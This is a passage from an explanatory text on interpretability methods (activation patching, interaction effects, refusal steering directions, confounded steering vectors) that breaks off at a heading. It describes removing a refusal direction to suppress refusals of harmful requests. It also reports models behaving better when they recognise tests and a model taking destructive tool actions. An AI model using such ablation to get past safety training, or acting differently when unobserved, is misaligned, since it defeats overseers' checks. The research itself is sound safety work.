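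They therefore added a test of completeness, which removes the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checks whether the two still perform alike. Removing random sets of heads, or whole classes of heads, produced only small differences. But a search for the worst case found sets whose removal opened a gap of 3.09 between the circuit and the model, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit is one of the most thoroughly studied in a language model, but it is incomplete by this stricter standard.

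The circuit did lead to a successful prediction. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name too should make it prefer the wrong name more often. With an extra sentence about Mary, the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. With an extra sentence about John, a control, the rate was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that a person could have thought of these sentences without the circuit.

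### The interaction inside every noising result

By 2026 noising had become the usual way to rank components, and researchers commonly took the result as the effect that passes through the component. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that it contains more than that:

NIE = PIE + INT

TE = PIE + PDE + INT

Both equations follow from the definitions by cancelling terms, so they hold for any model and metric. Whether they matter depends on the size of INT.

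In a transformer the bypass is always there, because each layer only adds to the running sum in the residual stream. If a researcher patches one head in layer 2, the contributions of layer 1 and of the other heads in layer 2 still flow past it. Write h for the head's output and r for everything else in the sum, with h′ and r′ for their corrupted values, and let Ψ be the rest of the network, which turns the sum into the output metric. Then

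INT = Ψ(h + r) − Ψ(h + r′) − Ψ(h′ + r) + Ψ(h′ + r′)

Suppose h and r are single numbers rather than vectors, both equal to 1, and their corrupted values are 0. If Ψ triples its input, INT is 6 − 3 − 3 + 0 = 0. If Ψ squares its input, INT is 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2, because the same change in h has a larger effect when r is 1 than when r is 0. Real networks contain many nonlinear functions, including layer normalisation and the softmax in attention.

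Vaidyanathan and colleagues turn this into a bound:

|INT| ≤ ‖δM‖ × ‖δB‖ × (maximum curvature of Ψ)

Here ‖δM‖ is the distance between the component's clean and corrupted outputs, ‖δB‖ is the same distance for the bypass, and curvature is the size of the second derivative in the region that the four runs span. In the squaring example, the interaction equals the bound, 1 × 1 × 2. The interaction is zero if either distance is zero or if Ψ is a straight-line function in that region. Similar prompts keep both distances small, which is how Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain the near-perfect sums that Vig's group obtained after changing a single pronoun.

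To see how much interaction matters in practice, they ranked every attention head by denoising and again by noising, then measured how well the rankings agreed (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is none). This table shows the results for GPT-2 small.

| Task | Difference between clean and corrupted prompt | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Match verb to subject | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
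| Indirect object | The two names trade places | 0.919 |
| Complete a later year ("from 1732 to 17…") | The first year's ending becomes 01 | 0.513 |
| Indirect object | Three unrelated names | 0.509 |

Agreement on a gender-bias task fell between these, at 0.603. In larger models, agreement could be much lower, at 0.15 for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for the year task in GPT-2 XL.

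These correlations weight every head equally, although most heads have very little effect. In the indirect-object data for GPT-2 small, the denoising effect falls only from 0.020 to −0.012 between rank 19 and rank 129, so more than a hundred heads are practically tied. Some of the disagreement must therefore come from changes in the order of heads with almost no effect. This makes the values for individual heads better evidence. All are in units of logit difference, and L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero.

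| Head | Class | Denoising (PIE) | Interaction | Noising (NIE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name Mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| L9H6 | Name Mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| L10H10 | Backup Name Mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 |
| L8H6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| L10H7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

L9H9 ranks first of all 144 heads by denoising but twelfth by noising, where its effect is only 0.294 (2.575 − 2.281). Restoring its clean output helps greatly when the rest of the model is running on the wrong names, but corrupting that output does little harm when the rest is running on the right ones. L9H6 is the second most helpful head by denoising and one of the most harmful by noising. L8H6 ranks first by noising, yet restoring it in a corrupted run has no effect, because its signal about a repeated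 name only matters when the heads that depend on that signal also have access to the right names.

### Interaction as a diagnostic

Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue against removing the interaction, and they show what goes wrong with the available ways of doing so.

Ranking heads by denoising alone excludes interaction, since the PIE contains none, and so misses the heads that work only in combination. Noising places all nine of the circuit's Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token heads in its top 26, while denoising places only one of them there, L5H5, at rank 19. A researcher who used the denoising ranking could explain how the model copies a name but not how it picks the right one.

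Alternatively, one could choose prompts so similar that the interaction shrinks. When the corrupted prompt only swaps the two names, noising and denoising nearly agree, but none of the four Induction heads remain in noising's top 26. One of them, L5H5, ranks second when the corrupted prompt has three new names. The rankings agree with the swap because the experiment no longer reveals part of the mechanism.

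Their alternative is to report the interaction and interpret it. A value near zero means that a head's measured effect does not depend on which of the two prompts the rest of the model is processing, so the single-head result is adequate for that pair of prompts. A negative value means that the head has less effect when the rest of the model is in its clean state, as with redundancy. A positive value with a PIE near zero means that the head contributes only in combination with other components. This approach is sensible, but the interpretation relied on knowing the classes of heads in advance, and that knowledge is not available for most models. Wang and colleagues had identified most of the classes through path patching and by examining what each head attends to, and had found the backup heads by knocking out the Name Movers together.

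A head's interaction value can mislead because it shows that the head's effect depends on the rest of the model, but not on which part. Four of the eight backup heads behave much like Name Movers and have negative interactions, which suggests that they stand in for the Name Movers. Stand-ins should matter more once the Name Movers are gone, but the effects of three of these four heads barely change. The clearest stand-ins, L10H2 and L11H2, have small interactions. When the Name Movers are missing, the noising effect of L10H2 rises from 0.05 to 0.31, and that of L11H2 rises from −0.36 to 0.24, which means that L11H2 changes from harmful to helpful.

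Patching several components together introduces further interactions among them. In the year task, removing one perceptron layer of GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference by 0.374, and removing the next lowered it by 0.517. Removing both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects. Each layer partly compensates for the loss of the other, so testing them one at a time understates how much the model depends on the pair.

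A whole circuit can also interact with the heads outside it. Replacing the outputs of the 26 indirect-object heads with corrupted values lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Corrupting only the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44, so they help the model when the circuit is intact. Once the circuit is corrupted, they push the model towards the wrong name, and corrupting them too raises the logit difference by about 1.1. Whether those 118 heads count as "part of the mechanism" therefore depends on whether the circuit is intact.

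A full accounting would need a term for every group of two or more heads, and 26 heads form more than 67 million such groups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues accept that exact methods are infeasible for current models. They hope that measured interactions can narrow the search, but nobody has yet shown this at scale. They also found that interaction was negligible throughout 99 of 129 simple artificial transformers of the kind researchers often use to test circuit-finding methods. Those tests may therefore not show whether a method can handle interaction.

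### Choosing the corrupted prompt and the metric

Patching traces only what differs between the two prompts. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, patching from "The Louvre is in" into "The Colosseum is in" locates the parts of the model that process the landmark. Patching from an Italian translation would locate the parts that process the language, and might miss those that recall the city. For refusal, "poison a guest" and "greet a guest" differ in a word, in topic and in harmfulness, so a head that responds to any of the three could show an effect. Comparing "poison a guest" with "poison a rat" keeps the verb and changes the victim, which comes closer to isolating harm to people.

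Wang and colleagues used this dependence to find out what the Duplicate Token and Induction heads transmit. They patched these heads with values from sentences in which the repeated name was in a different position. This caused at least 88% of the drop in logit difference that came from patching the S-Inhibition heads themselves. Values from sentences with a different name in the same position caused less than 8% of that drop. The heads therefore mainly transmit the name's position rather than its identity.

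The results of patching also depend on how the prompt is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, used denoising to compare two common methods. One replaces a key word with a similar one, and the other adds random noise to the vector that represents it. An influential earlier study had used noise to argue that GPT-2 XL recalls facts in a band of early-to-middle layers. Zhang and Nanda reproduced the peak in patching effect at those layers with noise, but it was two to five times lower when they replaced words.

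They suggest that noise disrupts the model's mechanism as well as removing information. On clean indirect-object prompts, the Name Movers gave 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. With noise, these heads gave 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. Restoring the S-Inhibition heads' values then recovered only 49% of the logit difference, compared with 104% after word replacement. They call this evidence tentative, but it is a good reason to prefer real prompts.

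Even with real prompts, activation patching can miss a major component, depending on which words are corrupted. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John", denoising detected only one of the three Name Movers. When they changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead, almost every variant of the method found all three.

A poor metric can also hide components. After word replacement, the right name had an average probability of only 3%, so a patch could lower it by at most 3 percentage points on average, which made heads that work against the right answer hard to detect. Probability missed one of the two Negative Name Movers, and with three unrelated names it missed both. Logit difference, which has no lower limit, revealed them. However, Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a patch that simply damages the model can lower the wrong answer's score and so look like an improvement in logit difference.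 In a study of refusal, a patch that garbled the answer might lower the score of "Sure" and be mistaken for a safety effect.

A metric can also make independent components appear to interact. Suppose each of 100 neurons adds 0.047 to the logit difference between "he" and "she", independently of the others. Vig and colleagues measured the ratio of the two probabilities, which is the exponential of that difference. One neuron alone raises the ratio by 4.8%, an effect of 0.048, so the 100 individual effects sum to 4.8. All 100 together multiply the ratio by about 110, an effect of 109. These figures resemble the reported 4.0 and 112.3, although the neurons in this example do not interact on the logit scale. Vig and colleagues report that their findings held under several other metrics, so scale may not explain the whole gap, but a claim that components "work together" should specify the scale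 used.

### When a few components "are" the safety mechanism

If a study noises five attention heads and the model then complies with 90% of harmful requests, this shows that refusal depends on those heads while the rest of the model processes a harmful prompt. It doesn't show that the heads are the safety mechanism, because they might be like L5H5, which supplies one ingredient and has no effect when restored alone. A developer who strengthened such heads, or copied their outputs into another run, might get no extra refusals.

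Conversely, a head can matter even when noising it changes little. Measured by noising, L9H9 contributes a twelfth of the indirect-object logit difference, although it has the largest pure effect of any head. A guardrail with two redundant parts would survive the loss of either one, so a developer who tested the parts one at a time might call it robust. An attack or further training that disabled both could still remove it. Finding such pairs requires patching heads together, and the number of combinations grows far faster than the number of heads.

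A circuit can also be highly faithful but incomplete. If a model has two parallel routes to refusal, a circuit containing only one of them can reproduce every refusal in the test set. Researchers relying on that circuit would expect a jailbreak that blocks this route to succeed, but the other route may stop it. A correct prediction about unfamiliar prompts, like the one Wang and colleagues made about prompts that repeat the second name, would be stronger evidence for a proposed safety circuit.

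None of these four studies of real models patched a refusal, so we cannot learn from them how strongly the parts of a refusal mechanism interact. The low correlations in the larger GPT-2 models are a reason not to assume the interaction is small. A claim about "the" safety heads is therefore hard to assess without the corrupted prompts, the metric, and results from patching in both directions.

Patching a whole head replaces everything in its output that differs between the two prompts. The result shows where an influence passes, but not which feature has that influence, because a head's output may carry topic, tone and harmfulness together. Separating them requires more selective changes, such as editing the output along a single direction or using an interchange intervention, which swaps in the value of one proposed variable.

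## Steering directions as ways to control behaviour

Steering is more selective than patching a whole attention head because it changes an activation along only one direction. Researchers can compute the added vector, called a steering vector, from a few dozen example prompts.

### The difference in means

The usual method needs two sets of prompts, D⁺, which calls for the behaviour, and D⁻, which does not. For refusal, these are typically harmful and harmless requests. A researcher runs the model on both sets, records the activation h(x) for each prompt x at one layer and one token position, and subtracts one average from the other:

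v = (mean of h(x) over D⁺) − (mean of h(x) over D⁻)

This is the difference in means. To steer with it, the researcher replaces the activation h with

h + αv

while the model runs, where α sets the strength. A positive α pushes towards the behaviour and a negative one away from it.

Suppose each activation has two entries. Two harmful requests give (5, 4) and (3, 6), which average (4, 5), and two harmless ones give (0, 2) and (2, 0), which average (1, 1). The steering direction v is the harmful average minus the harmless one, or (3, 4). If a new harmless request has the activation (2, 1), steering with α = 1 moves that activation to (5, 5), close to the harmful average.

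The difference in means is closely related to a linear probe. For a property with only two values, it is proportional to the covariances in the formula that Emneby and colleagues give for a probe's weights. When the penalty is very large, it outweighs the variances in that formula, so the probe points along v. The difference in means therefore avoids the huge weights that an unpenalised probe can put on directions along which activations hardly vary.

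### Adding a vector and projecting one out

Instead of adding a multiple of v, a researcher can delete whatever the activation already contains along it. Let r be v rescaled to length 1, here (0.6, 0.8). Projecting the component out replaces h with

h − (h · r)r

The activation (2, 1) has a reading of 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2 along r. Subtracting 2r, or (1.2, 1.6), leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose reading is 0. The steered activation (5, 5) has a reading of 7, and subtracting 7r also leaves (0.8, −0.6).

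Projection thus makes activations identical if they differed only along r, whereas addition preserves their differences because it shifts every activation by the same amount. Projection also doesn't require choosing a strength, and reversing or rescaling v doesn't change its result.

A reading of zero may not be neutral. In the example, harmless requests average 1.4 along r and harmful ones 6.4, so projection lowers a request's reading below that of a typical harmless request. Srivastav avoided this with the language axis by setting the reading to its average instead of zero.

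### The refusal direction

Andy Arditi and colleagues applied both operations to refusal in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed a difference in means between harmful and harmless instructions taken from existing datasets.

Adding the direction to the models' residual stream while they processed harmless instructions made them refuse requests that they would normally have answered. Removing the direction largely suppressed refusal of harmful requests.

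In an online discussion of the work, Arditi calls inducing refusal by addition quite easy and agrees that it was not new. The effect can also be indiscriminate. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) chose 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts so that unsteered Gemma 2 9B refused exactly half of each group. When they added a safety-refusal direction at high strength, the model refused all 200, so its accuracy stayed at 50%. The vector pushed every prompt past the model's threshold for refusal but did not improve its ability to tell harmful requests from benign ones.

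### From control to mechanism

Experiments like these often serve as the basis for a claim about how a model works. Written out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Adding v produces the behaviour.
2. Removing v suppresses it.
3. Random directions do neither.
4. The model's own computation uses v.
5. Therefore v is the mechanism of the behaviour.

Steering experiments can support the first three premises. Leung (2026), in *Does a single direction mediate refusal?*, tested all three in a small reproduction on a chat model with 1.5 billion parameters. Removing the difference in means lowered refusal of harmful requests that were not used to compute it, while removing a random direction of the same size did not. Adding the difference in means raised refusal of harmless requests.

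Unlike the others, the fourth premise concerns runs in which nobody intervenes. In the toy model from the discussion of probes, it is false while the others are true. Harmful requests in that model have the activation (1, 1), harmless ones have (−1, −1), and the model refuses when s = 3h₁ is positive, where h₁ is the activation's first entry. The difference in means is v = (2, 2).

Adding v to a harmless activation gives (1, 1), so s = 3 and the model refuses. Projecting v out of a harmful activation leaves (0, 0), so s = 0 and the model complies. For the third premise, suppose the activation has another 2,498 entries that affect nothing. A random vector with the same length as v then typically has a component of only about 0.06 along h₁. Adding it to a harmless activation, where s = −3, changes s by about 0.17, far too little to cause a refusal.

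All three premises hold, but the model uses only h₁. The vector v works because it overlaps with h₁, and half of it lies along an entry that the later layers don't use. A monitor that measures v can therefore be wrong about a request for which the two entries differ. For example, an activation of (1, −1) has a reading of zero along v, as it would if v had been projected out, but s is still 3 and the model refuses.

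Steering can also cause a more serious mismatch. Activation patching inserts values that the model computed for a real prompt, while a researcher can make a steering vector any length. A large α may produce activations that no prompt would, and the later layers may respond through a route that is normally inactive. The first and second premises would then be true because of different parts of the network.

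To support the fourth premise, researchers would need other evidence that earlier layers set the reading along v in ordinary runs, that later layers depend on it, and that it carries the proposed meaning across different requests. Joad and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say they use their interventions to test whether directions are relevant to refusal, not to establish causal mediation.

The premises also don't support the conclusion that v is *the* mechanism, because even a model that uses v may use other directions too.

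### How many refusal directions are there?

If refusal depended on one internal variable, one might expect different methods to converge on a single direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) instead searched for whole regions of activation space in which every direction controls refusal. These regions are cones, which consist of all the combinations

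λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … with every λ at least 0

where the basis vectors b₁, b₂ and so on are perpendicular to one another. If b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), for example, the cone contains (0.6, 0.8) and every other direction between the two. A five-dimensional cone contains infinitely many directions, including five at right angles.

Wollschläger and colleagues used optimisation to find cones of increasing dimension in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They sampled 256 vectors from each cone and measured how well each vector controlled refusal. Every model they tested had effective cones of up to five dimensions.

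This is strong evidence against there being only one direction that controls refusal, but weaker evidence about how many variables the model uses. The optimisation selects directions for their effect on refusal, so it can find ones that the model doesn't ordinarily rely on. Perpendicular directions may also belong to the same mechanism, because later layers can combine them. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises the paper as showing that researchers must account for both linear and nonlinear effects to identify distinct mechanisms.

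Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, asked how few directions are enough to control a behaviour. They defined a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number t such that control improves or holds steady as more directions are used, up to t, and then levels off. Adding the directions to the model's activations had to induce the behaviour, and removing them had to suppress it. Incoherent answers counted as failures.

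The study used Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each kind of refusal, it computed 200 activation differences and extracted one, two, three or five directions from them. In the safety setting, the differences were between harmful and harmless requests. The study tested adding the directions on 50 harmless queries and removing them on 50 examples in each of four settings, with three sampled answers per query. One direction was enough for refusals that come from safety training, and using more made little difference.

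This is consistent with the five-dimensional cones, because the two groups counted different things. Wang, Miehling and colleagues counted how many directions have to be removed, while Wollschläger and colleagues counted how many would each be enough if removed alone. The first number can be one while the second is five, just as a string of five lights wired in series goes out when any one bulb is removed.

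Wang, Miehling and colleagues compared three methods of extracting a direction, and the choice of method mattered in one of the two models. K-means clustering with a single cluster returns the difference in means, and singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the dominant direction in the set of differences. Principal component analysis (PCA) first subtracts the average difference and then finds the main direction of what remains. All three gave reliable control in Qwen, but only K-means and SVD did in Llama. PCA's failure in Llama is unsurprising because it discards the average shift from harmless to harmful. Its success in Qwen suggests that a direction can control refusal without being the difference in means.

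Wang, Miehling and colleagues got a very different result for refusals unrelated to safety, such as when an instruction tells the model to decline every request, even one about nuclear fusion. Even five directions did not control these refusals reliably. Removing the directions was ineffective in all four settings in Llama, and in Qwen it made the answers less coherent. The safety directions did little to suppress these refusals either. The researchers conclude that refusal in general has a richer geometry than safety refusal.

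However, the two experiments differ in where they measure activations as well as in the kind of refusal they study. The safety directions come from activations at the end of the request, before the model answers, while the general directions come from activations at the end of the answer, after the model has written its refusal. The general directions may therefore reflect how refusals are worded instead of what leads the model to refuse. Until someone computes both kinds of direction at the same position, the results do not show that general refusal needs more dimensions.

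### Different directions, similar effects

Joad and colleagues divided refusals into categories, including hate speech, help with crimes, requests that lack necessary information and questions that treat the model as a human being. They computed 11 directions, each from 32 prompts that call for some form of refusal and 32 benign ones.

Joad and colleagues measured the similarity between directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Typical values in Gemma were 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. They take this as evidence that the directions are distinct, with safety refusals forming one cluster and the other kinds of refusal forming another.

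Steering with them nevertheless had similar effects. Each pair of figures in the table gives the percentages of harmful and benign prompts refused, in that order. Without steering, all the figures are 50%.

| Direction computed from | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 97 / 100 |
| Requests beyond the model's abilities | 98 / 97 | 92 / 90 | 97 / 100 |
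| Questions that treat the model as human | 100 / 97 | 88 / 85 | 96 / 100 |
| Incomplete requests | 92 / 94 | 65 / 70 | 50 / 47 |

Joad and colleagues describe the directions as a shared control knob, and the data mostly support this description. However, the direction for incomplete requests had almost no net effect in Qwen, so not every refusal-related direction works in every model. The test also can't detect differences between directions where nearly every figure is close to 100%. At lower strengths, the directions for refusals unrelated to safety took effect somewhat more gradually.

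The overlap between the directions may explain much of the similarity. Joad and colleagues steered Gemma by moving activations 100 units along a chosen direction. If a second direction has a cosine of 0.5 with the first, the same edit also moves the activation 50 units along the second. Two directions can therefore seem to control behaviour separately when both work through a component they share.

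Some of the overlap comes from how the directions were computed. Ten of the 11 use the same pool of benign prompts, so the same benign average appears in each subtraction. Suppose the average activations for the benign prompts and two other groups of prompts are equally far apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle. The lines from the benign corner to the other two meet at 60°, and the cosine of 60° is 0.5. A typical cosine of 0.4 to 0.6 is thus about what one would expect even if two kinds of refusal shared nothing except their difference from the benign prompts.

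Joad and colleagues found better evidence for a shared component by using sparse autoencoders to split activations into features. Some of the features that were active mainly during refusals recurred across categories, while others were specific to one or a few. Adding the average direction of ten refusal features made Gemma and Llama refuse more often. Random sets of features had a much weaker and less regular effect.

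The directions also produced different kinds of refusal. The one for questions that treat the model as human led to answers stressing that the model is not a person, and the one for incomplete requests led to short expressions of confusion. Removing a single direction from Qwen eliminated between about 1% and 74% of refusals, depending on the direction. Similar effects from adding two directions are therefore poor evidence that they play the same role in a model.

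Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, avoided the shared benign pool by giving each kind of abstention its own matched pairs of prompts. They considered three reasons not to answer: the question is ambiguous, the answer is beyond the model's knowledge, or the request is harmful. The two prompts in a pair share a template and differ only in the part that gives the reason to abstain. For instance, "Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*?" is paired with the same question about a novel that does not exist.

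Itai and colleagues computed each direction from 64 pairs and tested it on 128 others, mainly in Qwen3-4B. At a strength of 16, adding a direction in the middle layers made the model decline more answerable questions, for all three reasons. Subtracting it made the model decline fewer of the questions it should decline. Adding a direction could not raise refusal of harmful requests, because the model already refused all of them. Random vectors had no clear effect in the single run of that control.

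The cosine between the most effective directions was 0.19 for missing knowledge and harm, 0.16 for ambiguity and missing knowledge, and 0.09 for ambiguity and harm. These values are far below those Joad and colleagues reported, but above the range of about ±0.02 for random directions in this model. Itai and colleagues conclude that the three directions share a component.

Steering for one reason could also affect the others. Subtracting the harm direction led the model to invent an actress for a fictitious film role that it had previously said it did not recall. Steering with the harm direction also changed how the model handled ambiguous questions, but steering with the ambiguity direction left refusal of harmful requests unchanged. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so the overlap between the directions cannot fully explain this difference. The model's response to harmful requests may be further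 from the point at which it would change, so that an equally small push changes only its response to ambiguous ones.

Together, these studies make it hard to argue that refusal has only one direction. A single direction seems to be enough to control safety refusal in small and medium-sized open models, but many different directions work. A successful steering experiment cannot show which of them, if any, the model uses.

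### When steering fails

The first premise is usually a claim about averages, and an average can look good even when many individual cases fail. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun and colleagues, 2025) computed steering vectors for many behaviours, using 250 training examples and 500 test examples for each combination of behaviour and prompt format. It measured success by the logit difference, which should rise when steering works.

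Steering raised the logit difference on average with every prompt format, but lowered it in 29% to 43% of examples, depending on the format. For the six behaviours hardest to steer, it lowered the logit difference in around half of examples, and the average effect was negative with some formats.

A steering vector averaged over several prompts can move some of them away from the behaviour. Suppose that the behaviour changes the activations of two prompts by (1, 0) and those of a third by (−0.8, 0.6). The average change is v = (0.4, 0.2). The component of v along the third prompt's change is 0.4 × (−0.8) + 0.2 × 0.6 = −0.2, so adding v moves this prompt away from the behaviour, although it moves the other two towards it.

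*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun et al., 2026) found that agreement among the training examples' individual changes predicts how well steering works. It measured agreement as the average cosine between each example's change and the resulting vector. When agreement was higher, steering had larger effects and moved fewer examples the wrong way. The distribution of the changes' lengths varied little between datasets, so the study attributes unreliable steering mainly to inconsistent direction.

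Low agreement also casts doubt on the fourth premise. If a behaviour changes different activations in different directions, no single direction represents it, and v is only an average of several changes. High agreement is less informative. In the toy model above, every pair of harmful and harmless requests differs by (2, 2), so agreement is perfect even though the model ignores one of the two entries.

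Refusal is easier to steer than many of these behaviours, but the result still depends on the examples used to compute the vector. *Genesis Steering* (Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues, 2026) applied the same formula to seven safety datasets, with 128 refused and 128 answered examples from each, and tested the vectors in two models built on Llama 3.1 8B. It measured steerability as the share of prompts that a vector can switch from refusal to compliance or the reverse, averaged over the two directions.

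| Source of examples | Tülu-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix (in Tülu's training data) | 0.990 | 0.960 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.977 | 0.935 |
| WildJailbreak (in Tülu's training data) | 0.956 | 0.907 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.929 | 0.794 |
| CoCoNot, examples left out of Tülu's training data | 0.928 | 0.887 |
| CoCoNot, examples in Tülu's training data | 0.924 | 0.867 |
| Do-Not-Answer | 0.730 | 0.667 |

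Bodin and colleagues propose that a model's own training data give the best vectors. The evidence for this is mixed. HH-RLHF was not part of the Tülu training mixture they studied, but it outperforms two of the three datasets that were. The ranking is also nearly the same in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is not known to have trained on any of them. Some datasets may give better vectors because they contain clearer contrasts. The table does show that the difference in means for refusal depends on which prompts a researcher chooses, so it is not a fixed property of a model.

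The high scores also need careful interpretation, because a prompt counts as switched if any tested strength produces the desired answer. A steerability of 0.99 therefore does not mean that one setting works for 99% of prompts, which is what someone using steering as a guardrail would need.

### Steering in system cards

In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic used steering to test explanations of behaviour in models far larger than those discussed so far. It published the results in system cards, which are developers' reports on their tests of new models. One concern was evaluation awareness, meaning signs that a model classifies its situation as a test. A model that behaves well only when it classifies its situation as a test would look safer in testing than it is in use.

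The best-known case is in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Anthropic's researchers found that evaluation-related features became more active as training went on. They then steered against those features, and against vectors computed from contrasting sentences that described a scenario as fictional or real. The model less often mentioned being tested, and in some cases it gave more misaligned responses. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a commentary on LessWrong, puts the change at 0% to 8%.

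Here steering tests the causal claim that the model behaves well partly because it represents the situation as a test. Suppressing these representations should then increase misaligned responses. But if the 8% figure is right, 92% of responses stayed acceptable under steering. Either most of the good behaviour does not depend on the steered representations, or the steering only partly suppressed them.

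The increase could also occur because steering disrupts safety training in general, or because the vector carries something else that distinguishes fictional from real scenarios. Random vectors of equal length address only the first possibility. According to the news site gentic.news, Anthropic repeated the steering with a more demanding control in its later system card for Claude Opus 4.6. The team steered with vectors for the contrast between evaluation and deployment, and with many vectors computed from other contrasting texts. If unrelated contrasts changed the model's behaviour just as much, the effect would not be evidence about evaluation awareness.

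Experiments on open models suggest that the role of evaluation awareness varies. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025), steering towards test awareness made models carry out hypothetical harmful tasks more often. With tasks based on real data, the effect differed between models, so a result for one model is a poor guide to another. In Qwen3, steering away from test awareness doubled how often the model carried out harmful tasks.

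The 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview adds measurements from unsteered runs, which the other experiments lack. According to *Section 4b*, a set of notes on the card, Anthropic investigated why the model sometimes took destructive actions while using software tools. Steering with vectors for positive emotions such as calm shortened the model's deliberation and made destructive actions more frequent. Steering with vectors for frustration, or for a cautious and perfectionist persona, had the opposite effect. In runs without steering, activations just before destructive actions were higher along the positive-emotion vectors and lower along the others.

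The unsteered runs are relevant to the fourth premise because they show that the readings vary with the behaviour when nobody intervenes. A direction that worked only under steering need not show this pattern. This is only a correlation, however. A task that resembles routine work could raise the reading for calm and separately lead to hasty action. Together, the steered and unsteered results make it more plausible that the model uses these directions, but a common cause could still explain the pattern in unsteered runs.

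## Confounding in the way a steering direction is found

A difference in means contains everything that differs on average between two sets of prompts, including things the researcher did not mean to measure. If the harmful examples are mostly about weapons and the harmless ones mostly about cooking, the vector will point partly from cooking to weapons. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Explainable Guardrails for Large Language Models*, treated this as a problem of causal inference. They argued that topic distorts the vector even when both sets cover the same topics, and built a guardrail called LLMGuardrail to correct for it.

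### A causal graph for a pair of prompts

Chu and colleagues divide each prompt into a steering prompt S, which sets the direction of the answer, and a semantic prompt C, which supplies the topic. In their example pair, "I love talking about weddings" and "I hate talking about weddings", the words "love" and "hate" are the steering prompts and the rest is the semantic prompt.

In a causal graph, an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. A backdoor path between X and Y starts with an arrow pointing into X. For example, X ← C → Y is a backdoor path through the confounder C. To estimate the effect of X on Y, a researcher has to block every such path.

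Ordinary text probably has a backdoor path of this kind, since people presumably write "love" more often about weddings than about taxes. Pairing the prompts blocks the path because every topic appears once with "love" and once with "hate", so the topic no longer influences which steering word the model receives.

Chu and colleagues accept this but include another arrow in their graph, from the topic to R, the representation from which they extract the steering vector. They argue that a model may have learned from its training data to associate weddings with happiness, so the topic alone could push the activations in the positive direction. As evidence, they gave several models neutral prompts with no steering prompt and classified the activations with a probe. The probe labelled some prompts positive and others negative, in proportions that differed between models.

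### How LLMGuardrail builds and applies its vector

To choose layers, the method first trains a linear probe at each layer to predict the attribute of interest, such as toxicity, and keeps the layers where the probe is most accurate, usually in the middle of the network. This step relies only on association, but it may still be a useful shortcut. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) found that simple measures of how well two groups of activations separate strongly predict steering success, though it warns that an unknown third variable could cause both the separation and the success.

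LLMGuardrail then trains a small replacement for each chosen layer's output, using two losses:

L = L_pre + α L_debias

The prediction loss L_pre penalises the modified model when its output departs from the original model's. The debiasing loss L_debias uses an adversary, a small network that learns to predict whether the output has the desired attribute from the activations at the topic's tokens. A gradient reversal layer flips the sign of the adversary's gradient before it reaches the replacement layer, which therefore learns to make the prediction harder. Ideally, the activations at the topic's tokens eventually contain no information about whether the output has the attribute.

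It is unclear whether this removes the topic's influence, because Chu and colleagues define the adversary's label only as the direction of the output. The label could follow either the steering prompt or what the model actually writes. If it follows the steering prompt, the topic cannot predict it, because the topic is identical within a matched pair. The adversary could then succeed only by detecting information that attention carries from the steering prompt to later tokens, including the topic's, and this is part of the effect that the vector should capture. If the label depends on what the model writes, the topic may help to predict it, and the loss can work as intended.

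After training, the method runs the pairs through the modified layers, subtracts the negative activation from the positive one at each token, and averages over tokens and samples. The result, Δ, is a difference in means computed from modified activations. To steer, LLMGuardrail replaces each activation r with

r + β (r · Δ / ‖Δ‖²) Δ

This multiplies the component of r along Δ by 1 + β and leaves the rest of r unchanged. Setting β to −1 would remove that component, while the value that worked best, about 2, triples it. A component of 1 becomes 3, but a component of −1 becomes −3, further from the desired direction. The published rule doesn't correct for negative components. It still worked better on average than adding Δ to every activation. On one benchmark, 13.01% of Llama2-7b's outputs were toxic under the published rule, compared with 19.10% when Δ was added to every activation.

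### Results on models from 2023

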